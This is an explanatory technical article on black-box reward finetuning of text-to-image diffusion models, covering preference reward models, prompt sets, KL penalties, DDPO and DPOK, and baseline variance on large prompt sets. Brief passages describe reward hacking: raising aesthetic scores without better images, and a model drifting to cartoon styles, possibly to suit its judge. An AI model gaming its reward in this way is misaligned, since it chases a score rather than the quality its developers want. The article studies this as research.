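# Black-box reward finetuning of text-to-image diffusion models on large prompt sets

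## What is being trained, and what makes its reward a black box?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through a series of small denoising steps, guided by a written description called the prompt. Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 are early, widely known examples. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images from the web, and it learns to produce similar pictures. But users want pictures that are pleasant to look at and contain the objects they asked for, in the right number. A model that faithfully imitates its training images often fails to meet either requirement.

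Reward finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training meant to close this gap. The model generates images for a list of prompts, a separate program scores each image, and the training rule adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score. The scoring program is usually a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like an image given its prompt. A finetuning method is black-box if it uses nothing from the scoring program except the score.

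The recipe comes from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Applying it to images was not straightforward, because a diffusion model does not assign its output a probability in the simple way a language model does.

### How the model makes an image

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, set out the standard equations. The original training takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

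$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as $t$ rises from 1 to $T$, so that $x_T$ is close to pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error. To generate a new image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and then repeats

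$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The full sequence from $x_T$ down to $x_0$ is the denoising trajectory.

In this update the current state and the prompt determine everything except the last term, which adds noise of a fixed size. One denoising step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the weights and whose variance does not:

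$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is, up to a constant, minus the squared distance from the mean. Adding up the steps gives the log-probability of a whole trajectory, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, write it:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = -\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{\sigma_t^2} + C .$$

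The probability of a recorded trajectory is easy to compute. A program runs the network once at each step and measures how far the actual next state was from the mean that the network predicts. If finetuning moves the mean towards that next state, the trajectory becomes more probable.

The probability of the final image alone is another matter. Many trajectories can end in the same picture, and its probability is the integral over all of them,

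$$\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int \pi_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T},$$

which runs over every possible value of every intermediate state. With 50 steps, the number that Deng and colleagues use, nobody can evaluate it exactly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, concluded from the missing likelihood that diffusion models could not take over the reinforcement learning recipe of language models. They were right about images and too pessimistic about trajectories: most of the methods that followed simply work with the trajectory's probability instead.

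The trick needs noise at every step. DDIM, a popular faster sampler, sets $\sigma_t$ to zero, so all randomness comes from the starting noise and the formula above no longer works. Flow-matching models, which make up most generators since 2024, have the same problem. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) defines them as models that learn a velocity. Training mixes an image and a noise sample along a straight line, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. The model then generates an image by solving an ordinary differential equation that follows the learned velocity from noise to image, with no randomness after the start. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, puts noise back into each step, which makes the steps Gaussian again and restores a sum of squared errors.

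### Scores that come from human choices

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two images for one prompt and picks the better one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, state the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that people choose image $x_w$ over image $x_l$ is

$$P(x_w \succ x_l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),$$

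where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ here denotes the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between images of the same prompt enter this loss. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave it unchanged, so the loss by itself gives no reason to compare a score for one prompt with a score for another.

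ImageReward was the first general-purpose model of this kind. Xu and colleagues took prompts written by real users, with four to nine images each. They hired annotators to rate the images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then rank them. This produced 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The model builds on BLIP, a network that processes images and text together.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect preferences for PickScore without paid annotators. Users typed a prompt, received two images and clicked on the one they preferred, and a new image then replaced the one they rejected. The training set holds 583,747 of these choices. PickScore is a finetuned version of CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in one shared space. The score is the inner product of the image and prompt vectors, multiplied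 by a learned constant.

HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) is also a finetuned CLIP. For its data, a team of 57 contractors made 798,090 choices among some 434,000 images, which included real photographs and the output of nine generators.

PickScore agrees with the user's choice in 70.5% of cases on its own test set, compared with 68.0% for human judges who did not know what the user had in mind. HPSv2's accuracy is 83.3% on its own test set but only 65.7% on ImageReward's. The second figure is probably more relevant here, because ImageReward's test images all come from Stable Diffusion, and reward finetuning also compares images from a single generator. HPSv2's test pairs set strong generators against weak ones, which makes many choices easy. Human annotators agree with one another only 65.3% of the time on ImageReward's pairs, so there may be little room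 for improvement.

Scores in Wu and colleagues' benchmark also vary with the prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 averages 27.27 on photo prompts and 26.61 on concept-art prompts. That gap is more than twice the improvement from v1.4 to v2.0 on any of their four prompt lists. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality, but whatever its cause, it will affect a training rule that pools raw scores across prompts.

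The LAION aesthetic score works differently. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, trained a linear model on CLIP's image vectors to predict the answer to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The prompt is not an input at all. An attractive picture of a lake scores the same whether the user asked for a lake or a giraffe, which makes this reward convenient for demonstrating reward hacking, the raising of scores without better images. (LAION provided the predictor's selections to the developers of Stable Diffusion v1, who trained on the images with a predicted score of 5 or more.)

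Newer scorers replace CLIP and BLIP with vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 1.17 million comparisons. It outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single score, to represent uncertainty where annotators are inconsistent. A revision, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds 212,000 comparisons of images from a single recent generator, with separate labels for faithfulness to the text and for beauty. It was developed because HPSv3's scores for images of the same prompt drew closer together as finetuning went on, leaving less and less to learn from.

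All the preference models discussed so far have a weakness in judging spatial relations, which matters for finetuning. Su and colleagues fixed an image and tested which of two captions each scorer rated higher, with 50% as chance. The older models were good at rejecting a caption with an invented object, but on spatial relations such as "A is above B", ImageReward scored 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPSv2 50.0%. A generator can hardly learn where to place objects from a score that does not depend on their positions. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, still below the 97.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues treat as its base model (Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL).

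### Scores from detectors, text readers and other judges

A program can check properties like these directly from the image. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) runs an object detector on the image and checks whether the objects requested in the prompt are present, in the right number, position and colour. GenEval began as a benchmark, and later work used it as a training reward.

Text rendering has a similar check. An optical character recognition program reads the image, and the reward, as *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) defines it, is

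$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right),$$

where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the rendered text into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of requested characters. A shop sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" earns 0.75.

A general-purpose model can also supply the reward. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) prompts Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial vision-language model, to choose the better of two images. It presents each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position, and uses each image's win rate within its group as the reward.

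A reward's gradient is a list of numbers giving how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Counts of detected objects and edit distances have no useful gradient because they stay flat and then jump. A commercial model that returns only a verdict does not expose its gradient. But PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are ordinary neural networks whose gradients anyone can compute. Deng and colleagues still test their black-box method on PickScore and HPSv2, so "black-box" describes how a method uses a reward more than what the reward is.

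### Prompts without images

Black-box finetuning needs a list of prompts and no images, since the model supplies the images itself. In the larger experiments of Deng and colleagues each of 1,000 rounds draws 64 prompts and generates 8 images for each, which comes to 512,000 images and as many reward queries. The choice of prompts is then the main decision about data. These are the sets that recur in the literature:

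| Prompt set | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Animal names | 45 | Template "A painting of a …" with a common animal |
| HPDv2, training | 107,515 | DiffusionDB prompts after rewriting by ChatGPT, and 28,172 photo captions |
| HPDv2, benchmark | 3,200 | Same sources; 800 each for animation, concept art, painting and photo |
| Pick-a-Pic v1, training | 37,523 | Users of the web application |
| Pick-a-Pic v1, test | 500 | Same application, one prompt per user |
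| DiffusionDB | 1.8 million | Users of Stable Diffusion on the chat platform Discord |
| GenEval | 553 | Templates in six categories, such as counting and position |

DiffusionDB (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) is by far the largest of these prompt sets. It holds 14 million images, but many share a prompt; *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) counts 1.8 million distinct prompts. The prompts are not a neutral sample of what people might ask for. Wu and colleagues found the name of one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, in about 15% of them and the word "artstation", the name of an art website, in 28.5%, so for HPDv2 they had ChatGPT strip the style words and rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. Pick-a-Pic is uneven in another way, because prompts that occur more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of its distinct prompts but 34.9% of its examples.

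An unseen prompt is one that the finetuning did not use, but it can still resemble the training prompts, as the table shows. The HPDv2 benchmark prompts come from the same pipeline as the HPDv2 training prompts, so a model that trains on the training prompts and does well on the benchmark has generalised to new sentences of a familiar kind. The similarity is even greater for template prompts, because combining objects, numbers, colours and positions can produce thousands of new prompts that look much like the old ones.

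### The objective

Finetuning on reward alone would let the model drift anywhere that scores well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{c}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{x_0\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the finetuned model's distribution has moved from it. According to Deng and colleagues, the penalty preserves the original model's general abilities and keeps the images close to those on which the reward model is accurate.

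The KL term contains the intractable probability of the final image, so in practice a penalty on whole trajectories takes its place. This is a safe substitute, because the divergence between trajectories equals the divergence between final images plus a term that is never negative, for differences in the route taken to each image. The substitute can overstate the drift but cannot understate it, and maximising the new objective maximises a lower bound on the original one. It is also computable. When both models use the same step variances, it reduces to the expected sum, over trajectories from the finetuned model, of

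$$\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,c)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

Values of $\beta$ depend on the scale of the reward and on how the code averages the terms, so they are hard to compare across experiments. Deng and colleagues set it to $3\times10^{-6}$ for their HPDv2 runs and to 10 in a run on the aesthetic score. Some methods drop the penalty, and *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling* leaves it out of most experiments because it slows training.

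### Three ways to raise the reward

If the reward has a gradient, training can use it directly. The program generates an image, computes how the reward changes with each pixel, and passes that information back through the denoising steps to the weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, does this for only one step. It runs the sampler to a random point between steps 30 and 40 of 40, predicts the finished image from there and backpropagates through that prediction. DRaFT extends the chain to a fixed number of steps. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, uses a random number of steps, up to the full 50, because backpropagating through the whole chain every time made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They estimate that a naive version would need about a terabyte of graphics memory. Training small add-on matrices instead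 of the full weights halves this, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduces it to 15 gigabytes. AlignProp reached higher rewards in fewer training steps than reinforcement learning did.

Diffusion-DPO needs neither the reward gradient nor a reward model. It takes a fixed collection of image pairs with human choices, such as Pick-a-Pic, and trains the generator directly to favour the chosen images relative to a frozen copy of itself. It takes little compute because it generates no images during training, but this also means that the training images do not change as the model improves. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of this using their own method rather than Diffusion-DPO. They compared two runs with the same number of reward queries and updates. One learned from 51,200 images that the original model had generated in advance, and the other from fresh images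 at every round. The run with fresh images overtook the other after about 10 of its 100 rounds and kept improving. The experiment used only the 45 animal prompts and measured improvement by the training reward itself, so it shows that fresh samples help to raise the score but not that they improve quality by the same margin.

Black-box online training repeatedly generates images with the current model, scores them and updates the weights from the scores, so the model always learns from its own latest output. DDPO and DPOK, both from 2023, do this with a policy gradient, which makes sampled steps more probable when they led to an above-average reward. The scorer can be anything that accepts a finished image, including detectors and text readers that backpropagation cannot use. The case for black-box training is weaker when the reward is only PickScore or HPSv2, since their gradients are available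 and Prabhudesai and colleagues object, with some justification, that reinforcement learning ignores them.

Discarding it leaves only one number per image. A round of the small experiment above generates 512 images at 50 steps each, which takes at least 25,600 passes through the network, and returns 512 scores. Each score depends on both the weights and the random noise in the trajectory, and the update has to separate their effects using only the scores and the recorded trajectories.

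## How can an image generator learn from a score that gives no gradient?

A diffusion model is originally trained to imitate a set of images, so the simplest way to use a score is to train the model to imitate its own images, with more weight on those that scored well. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward-weighted regression, and it was the first method people tried on text-to-image models. DDPO and DPOK, both from May 2023, replaced it with a policy gradient that uses the whole denoising trajectory.

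### Imitating the best samples

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, describe the general procedure as a loop. The program generates a batch of samples with the current model, then fits a new model to those samples by maximum likelihood, multiplying each sample's log-probability by its reward. If all rewards are positive and the fit is exact, one round turns the old distribution of images into

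$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x_0\mid c)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_0\mid c)\;r(x_0,c)}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[r]} .$$

Suppose that 90% of a model's images for a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the other 10% earn 3, for an average of 1.2. After one round, the shares become 75% and 25%, and the average rises to 1.5. Each round raises the average by the reward's variance divided by its mean, so the average cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all the images score the same. Štrupl and colleagues proved that the loop converges to the best possible policy, but their proof assumes an exact fit in each round, which a neural network does not provide.

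Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, ran a single round on Stable Diffusion v1.5. They combined 25 objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds to make 2,774 prompts, such as "two green dogs on the table". Labellers marked 27,528 generated images as good or bad, and a small network on top of CLIP learned to predict the marks. The finetuning loss weighted each generated image by its predicted reward, and also included ordinary training on 625,000 web images to keep the results natural.

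Nine raters then compared the finetuned model with the original on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of them preferred the finetuned model for its match to the prompt. Image quality fell slightly, and some pictures were oversaturated or had duplicated objects. Lee and colleagues also tested the original model without finetuning, generating 16 images per prompt and keeping the four with the highest predicted reward. At least seven raters preferred the selected images in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. One round of finetuning therefore gained little over selection, although selection has to generate the extra images every time someone uses the model.

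For diffusion models, reward-weighted regression is also inexact in principle. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, an article for general readers, describes two approximations. First, the method maximises the reward only approximately, even when the likelihood is known. Second, the likelihood of a finished image from a diffusion model cannot be computed, so the method uses the ordinary denoising loss, which comes from a bound on that likelihood. It therefore treats the finished image like any other training image and discards the denoising trajectory that produced it.

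### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The trajectory is worth keeping because the probability of each step is known exactly. *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* (Fan and Lee, 2023) was the first paper to train a diffusion model with a policy gradient on these steps. The goal was to generate good images in 10 denoising steps instead of 1,000. The reward came from a critic, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the update used the critic's value but not its gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any reward and called the result denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

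DDPO treats denoising as a game of $T$ moves:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$.
- The action is the choice of the next image $x_{t-1}$, which the sampler draws from the Gaussian $\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$.
- The chosen image becomes the next state, with no further randomness.
- The reward is zero at every move except the last, which earns $r(x_0,c)$.

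The total reward of a game is the score of the finished image, so a model that plays well generates images that score well. The expected reward for a prompt is an integral over trajectories, $\int \pi_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,r(x_0,c)\,dx_{0:T}$. Only the probability inside it depends on the weights. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, the gradient is

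$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

The starting noise contributes nothing to the gradient because its distribution does not depend on the weights. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so training does not require knowing how the score depends on the pixels. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which goes back to Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

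One number in one noisy image is enough to show the update. Suppose the network's mean for it is 1.0, the standard deviation of the step is 0.5, and the sampler happens to draw 1.2. The finished image later turns out to be better than usual for its prompt, with an advantage of +0.5. The derivative of a Gaussian's log-density with respect to its mean is the distance from the mean divided by the variance, so the push on the mean is

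$$0.5\times\frac{1.2-1.0}{0.5^2}=0.5\times 0.8=0.4 .$$

The push is towards the value the sampler drew. Backpropagation through the generator, not through the reward model, converts the push into weight changes. If the image had been worse than usual, with an advantage of −0.5, the push would have been −0.4, away from the drawn value.

This assigns credit crudely, because every number drawn at all 50 steps gets the same advantage, even though the draw of 1.2 may have had nothing to do with the good score. The update works only because, over many trajectories, accidental pushes tend to cancel while pushes that raise the score add up.

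The choice of baseline affects how quickly they cancel. The advantage of 0.5 could come from a score of 5.5 on a prompt whose images average 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying by the raw score instead would give a push of 4.4, or −4.4 if the sampler had drawn 0.8. Subtracting 5.0 makes these pushes eleven times smaller and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because draws above and below the mean balance out. DDPO keeps a running mean $m_c$ and standard deviation $s_c$ of the scores for each prompt separately, and computes

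$$A=\frac{r(x_0,c)-m_c}{s_c}.$$

When each prompt has its own average score, an image counts as a success only if it scores higher than the model's images usually do for that prompt. If all prompts shared one average, an ordinary image for a high-scoring prompt would also count as a success.

### Several updates from one batch

The REINFORCE formula holds only for samples from the current model. After one update the model is a slightly different one, and strictly the program should discard the batch and generate new images, at 50 denoising steps each. Importance sampling allows it to reuse them. Each step's contribution is multiplied by the ratio

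$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. Steps that the new model would take more often count for more. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, so DDPO adopts the clipped objective of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a method known as PPO. For each step it maximises

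$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

A step with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. If the ratio moves in the wrong direction, the step still contributes its full gradient, so later updates can correct the change.

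On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues got their best average normalised score, 0.82, with $\varepsilon=0.2$. Without clipping or a penalty, the score was −0.39, worse than an untrained policy. Black and colleagues found that diffusion models needed a far tighter limit and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001. In the example above, the ratio reaches 1.0001 when the mean moves from 1.0 to about 1.0001. A limit of 0.2 would never take effect there, since even moving the mean to 1.2 raises the density by only 8%.

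A full round of DDPO then goes as follows:

1. The program draws prompts, generates 256 images in 50 steps each and records every intermediate state.
2. The reward function scores the finished images.
3. The program converts each score into an advantage with the running statistics of its prompt.
4. It splits the 256 trajectories into four batches of 64 and makes one clipped update with each, summing the gradient over all 50 steps.
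5. It discards the images and starts again with the updated model.

Black and colleagues also tested a version that omits importance sampling and makes one update from all 256 images. It did slightly worse, probably because it makes fewer updates.

Training over repeated rounds can fail if it ignores classifier-free guidance, which Stable Diffusion normally uses to generate images. At each step, the network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference by a fixed weight. When Black and colleagues trained only the prediction with the prompt, performance collapsed after the first round. They suspected that the guidance weight no longer suited the changed model, so the model learned from worse images each round. Using the guided prediction in training as well as in sampling solved the problem. They showed this with a form of reward-weighted regression,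 and their DDPO runs also use guidance, with a weight of 5.

### What DDPO learned from a few hundred prompts

The experiments finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four rewards, chosen partly because they measure qualities that are hard to ask for in a prompt. For example, web captions rarely mention a picture's file size.

| Reward | Training prompts | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility: small JPEG file | 398 animals | Backgrounds disappear and surfaces become smooth |
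| Incompressibility: large JPEG file | 398 animals | High-frequency noise and sharp edges |
| LAION aesthetic score | 45 common animals | Photographs turn into drawings |
| Alignment with the prompt | 45 animals × 3 activities | Pictures match the prompt better and look like cartoons |

For the alignment reward, the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image in a sentence, and a program called BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning the description covers. The 135 prompts combine each animal with each of three activities, "riding a bike", "playing chess" and "washing dishes".

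With the same number of reward queries, DDPO scored higher than reward-weighted regression on all three rewards where Black and colleagues compared them. But their version of reward-weighted regression generated 10,000 images per round and DDPO only 256, so DDPO learned from fresher samples. To check whether this explained the gap, they split the regression's images into more and smaller rounds. This improved the reward up to a point and then reduced it, and no setting reached DDPO's final reward. This is fairly good evidence that the policy gradient itself is better, at least on these narrow prompt sets.

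The aesthetic results need more caution. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.63 with 20,000 reward queries. Universal guidance, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers each image with the scorer's gradient, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image. But Black later disclosed an error in the team's copy of the aesthetic predictor, involving number formats and CLIP's image encoder. The error may have contributed to the finetuned model's tendency to produce black-and-white line drawings. It does not affect the comparison of training methods much, since they all maximised the same faulty score.

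#### A dolphin riding a bike

The original model never produced a successful image for some alignment prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A policy gradient can only reinforce what the model already samples, and if every image for a prompt fails in the same way, the differences between their scores can't help correct that failure. Images for the dolphin prompt still improved during training. Black and colleagues attribute this to transfer: the model could sometimes put other animals on a bicycle, and learning from those images changed the shared weights in a way that also improved the dolphin images.

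The DDPO paper did not test this explanation by training on the dolphin prompt alone, but *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later did. With that single prompt, DDPO never produced an image containing a bicycle and only changed the style of the pictures. *DiffExp* then made the samples more varied by weakening the guidance early in the trajectory and putting extra weight on random words of the prompt, such as "bike". Bicycles began to appear and the reward rose. The experiment used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageReward instead of v1.4 and LLaVA, so it is not an exact replication, but it supports the explanation. It also supports training on many prompts together, since easier prompts can provide a signal that a hard one lacks.

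#### An unrequested change of style

Nearly all the images from the alignment run became more cartoon-like or artistic. The reward did not score style, and DDPO had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the model was free to change style. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the shift. Animals that play chess or wash dishes are probably more common in illustrations than in photographs, so cartoons may be the easiest way for the model to follow the prompt. Or LLaVA may recognise the content of simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily, in which case the model is partly adapting to the judge. No experiment tested these explanations separately.

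#### New animals, objects and activities

The effects of finetuning also extended to prompts outside the training set. While the model trained on 45 animals, Black and colleagues tracked its aesthetic score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a chair. The score rose almost as much for the new animals as for the training animals, and less for the objects. For the alignment model, they show only sample images, including a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam. Taking an exam was not one of the three training activities.

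This was encouraging for such a small training set, but this kind of transfer is fairly easy. The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a style that raises the score for a wolf can raise it for a toaster even if the model follows prompts no better than before. The test also used the same scorer as training. The duck is more interesting because depicting a new activity takes more than a change of style, but a few selected pictures cannot show how often the model succeeds.

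### DPOK and the cost of moving away

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed almost the same policy gradient independently. Their main concern was the damage to image quality that Lee and colleagues had seen, so they added a KL penalty that holds the finetuned model close to the original. Its justification is a lemma that bounds the divergence between final images by a sum over denoising steps:

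$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{x_t\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big]\Big].$$

The left-hand side is at most the divergence between whole trajectories. That divergence is a sum over denoising steps, because the probability of a trajectory is a product over steps and the logarithm turns the ratio of two such products into a sum. The initial noise adds no term because both models draw it from the same Gaussian.

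DPOK maximises $\alpha$ times the reward minus $\beta$ times this sum, but its update leaves out one term of that objective's gradient. The term accounts for how a change to an early step alters the noisy images that later steps receive, and hence their divergence. Fan and colleagues omitted it because it takes a lot of computation, and report that the simpler update already works well.

They also used a different baseline, a second network called the value function $V(x_t,c)$, which predicts the finished image's reward from a noisy intermediate image. The update multiplies each step's gradient by $r(x_0,c)-V(x_t,c)$. If the composition is already poor halfway through, the value function predicts a low reward from there on, which reduces the penalty on the later steps. DDPO's running average gives all steps of a trajectory the same advantage, so it cannot make this distinction. The value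 function does require training another network. For the prompt "a dog on the moon", adding it raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

Most of DPOK's experiments trained a separate model for each prompt. The four main prompts were for a green rabbit, a cat and a dog together, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Each run finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, using 20,000 generated images. Fan and colleagues compared these models with reward-weighted finetuning on 20,000 images from the original model. Both methods used a KL penalty. DPOK's policy gradient reached higher rewards on all four prompts, and eight human raters preferred its images for alignment and quality. Without the penalty, the model trained on the rabbit prompt produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

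Another single-prompt run corrected the original model's tendency to generate pictures of whiskey for "four roses", which is also the name of a whiskey brand. After finetuning, the model generated flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Two larger runs used 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of difficult test prompts. Each run generated 50,000 images and used the value function. On the training prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 for MS-COCO and from 0.13 to 0.58 for DrawBench, while the aesthetic score stayed about the same. These gains are much smaller than in the "four roses" run, and Fan and colleagues note that training on multiple prompts took longer and required more tuning and engineering.

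It is unclear how much DPOK's KL penalty contributed to the reward itself. Black and colleagues trained one DDPO model on DPOK's four main prompts together, without the penalty, and obtained higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than DPOK had reported after 20,000 reward queries. The aesthetic score for the wolf prompt began to fall within 25,000 queries, which suggests the model was starting to overfit to ImageReward. The two methods also differed in learning rate and baseline. DPOK's standard single-prompt setup apparently did not include the value function, so DDPO's normalised rewards may explain more of its lead than the missing penalty.

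Neither method had yet been tested on a varied list of prompts. DDPO's largest set was 398 animal names, so a run of 50,000 images gives about 126 images per name to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. With 100,000 prompts, the scale at which DDPO later failed, the same run would give only one image for every two prompts.

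## Why did training fail on 100,000 prompts in one study and work on 1.5 million in another?

Two teams applied DDPO's policy gradient to large prompt sets at about the same time and got opposite results. Deng and colleagues at Google trained on more than 100,000 prompts, and the model got worse. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest drew on 1.5 million prompts in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), and human raters preferred the finetuned model's images to the original's about four times in five.

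Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to DDPO's baseline. With so many prompts, DDPO cannot keep a useful average score for each one, so it uses a single average for all of them. But the Pinterest team, whose training worked, also chose to use a single average. A shared baseline makes training noisier, so it is plausibly part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

### What a shared baseline leaves in the advantage

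Some prompts score higher than others whatever the model does. Write $m_c$ for the average score of the model's images for prompt $c$, and $m$ for the average over all prompts. With a shared baseline, the advantage before scaling is

$$r-m=(r-m_c)+(m_c-m).$$

The term $r-m_c$ compares an image with other images for the same prompt, which is the comparison needed for training. The term $m_c-m$ depends only on which prompt the program drew.

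Suppose that two equally common prompts average 0.20 and 0.30, and that the scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.01. The shared baseline is 0.25. The variance within each prompt is $0.01^2=0.0001$, and the variance between the prompts is $0.05^2=0.0025$. About 96% of the advantage's variance therefore comes from the choice of prompt. After division by the standard deviation, four typical images get these advantages:

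| Image | Score | Own baseline | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring prompt, worse image | 0.19 | −1.00 | −1.18 |
| Low-scoring prompt, better image | 0.21 | +1.00 | −0.78 |
| High-scoring prompt, worse image | 0.29 | −1.00 | +0.78 |
| High-scoring prompt, better image | 0.31 | +1.00 | +1.18 |

With the shared baseline, the update makes the worse image for the high-scoring prompt more likely and the better image for the low-scoring prompt less likely.

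These mistakes cancel on average. For any number $b$ that does not depend on the image,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid c)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\!\int\pi_\theta(x\mid c)\,dx=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

where $x$ stands for the whole trajectory. The gap $m_c-m$ is such a number, so subtracting a shared baseline gives the same expected gradient as subtracting a separate one for each prompt. Only the noise grows. If the size of $\nabla\log\pi$ is unrelated to the score, the variance of the gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the mean squared advantage before scaling, which is 0.0026 here instead of 0.0001. The shared baseline would then need about 26 times as many images for an equally precise gradient.

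The cancellation is exact only when clipping has no effect. DDPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores, which changes the expected gradient by giving extra weight to prompts whose images all score about the same.

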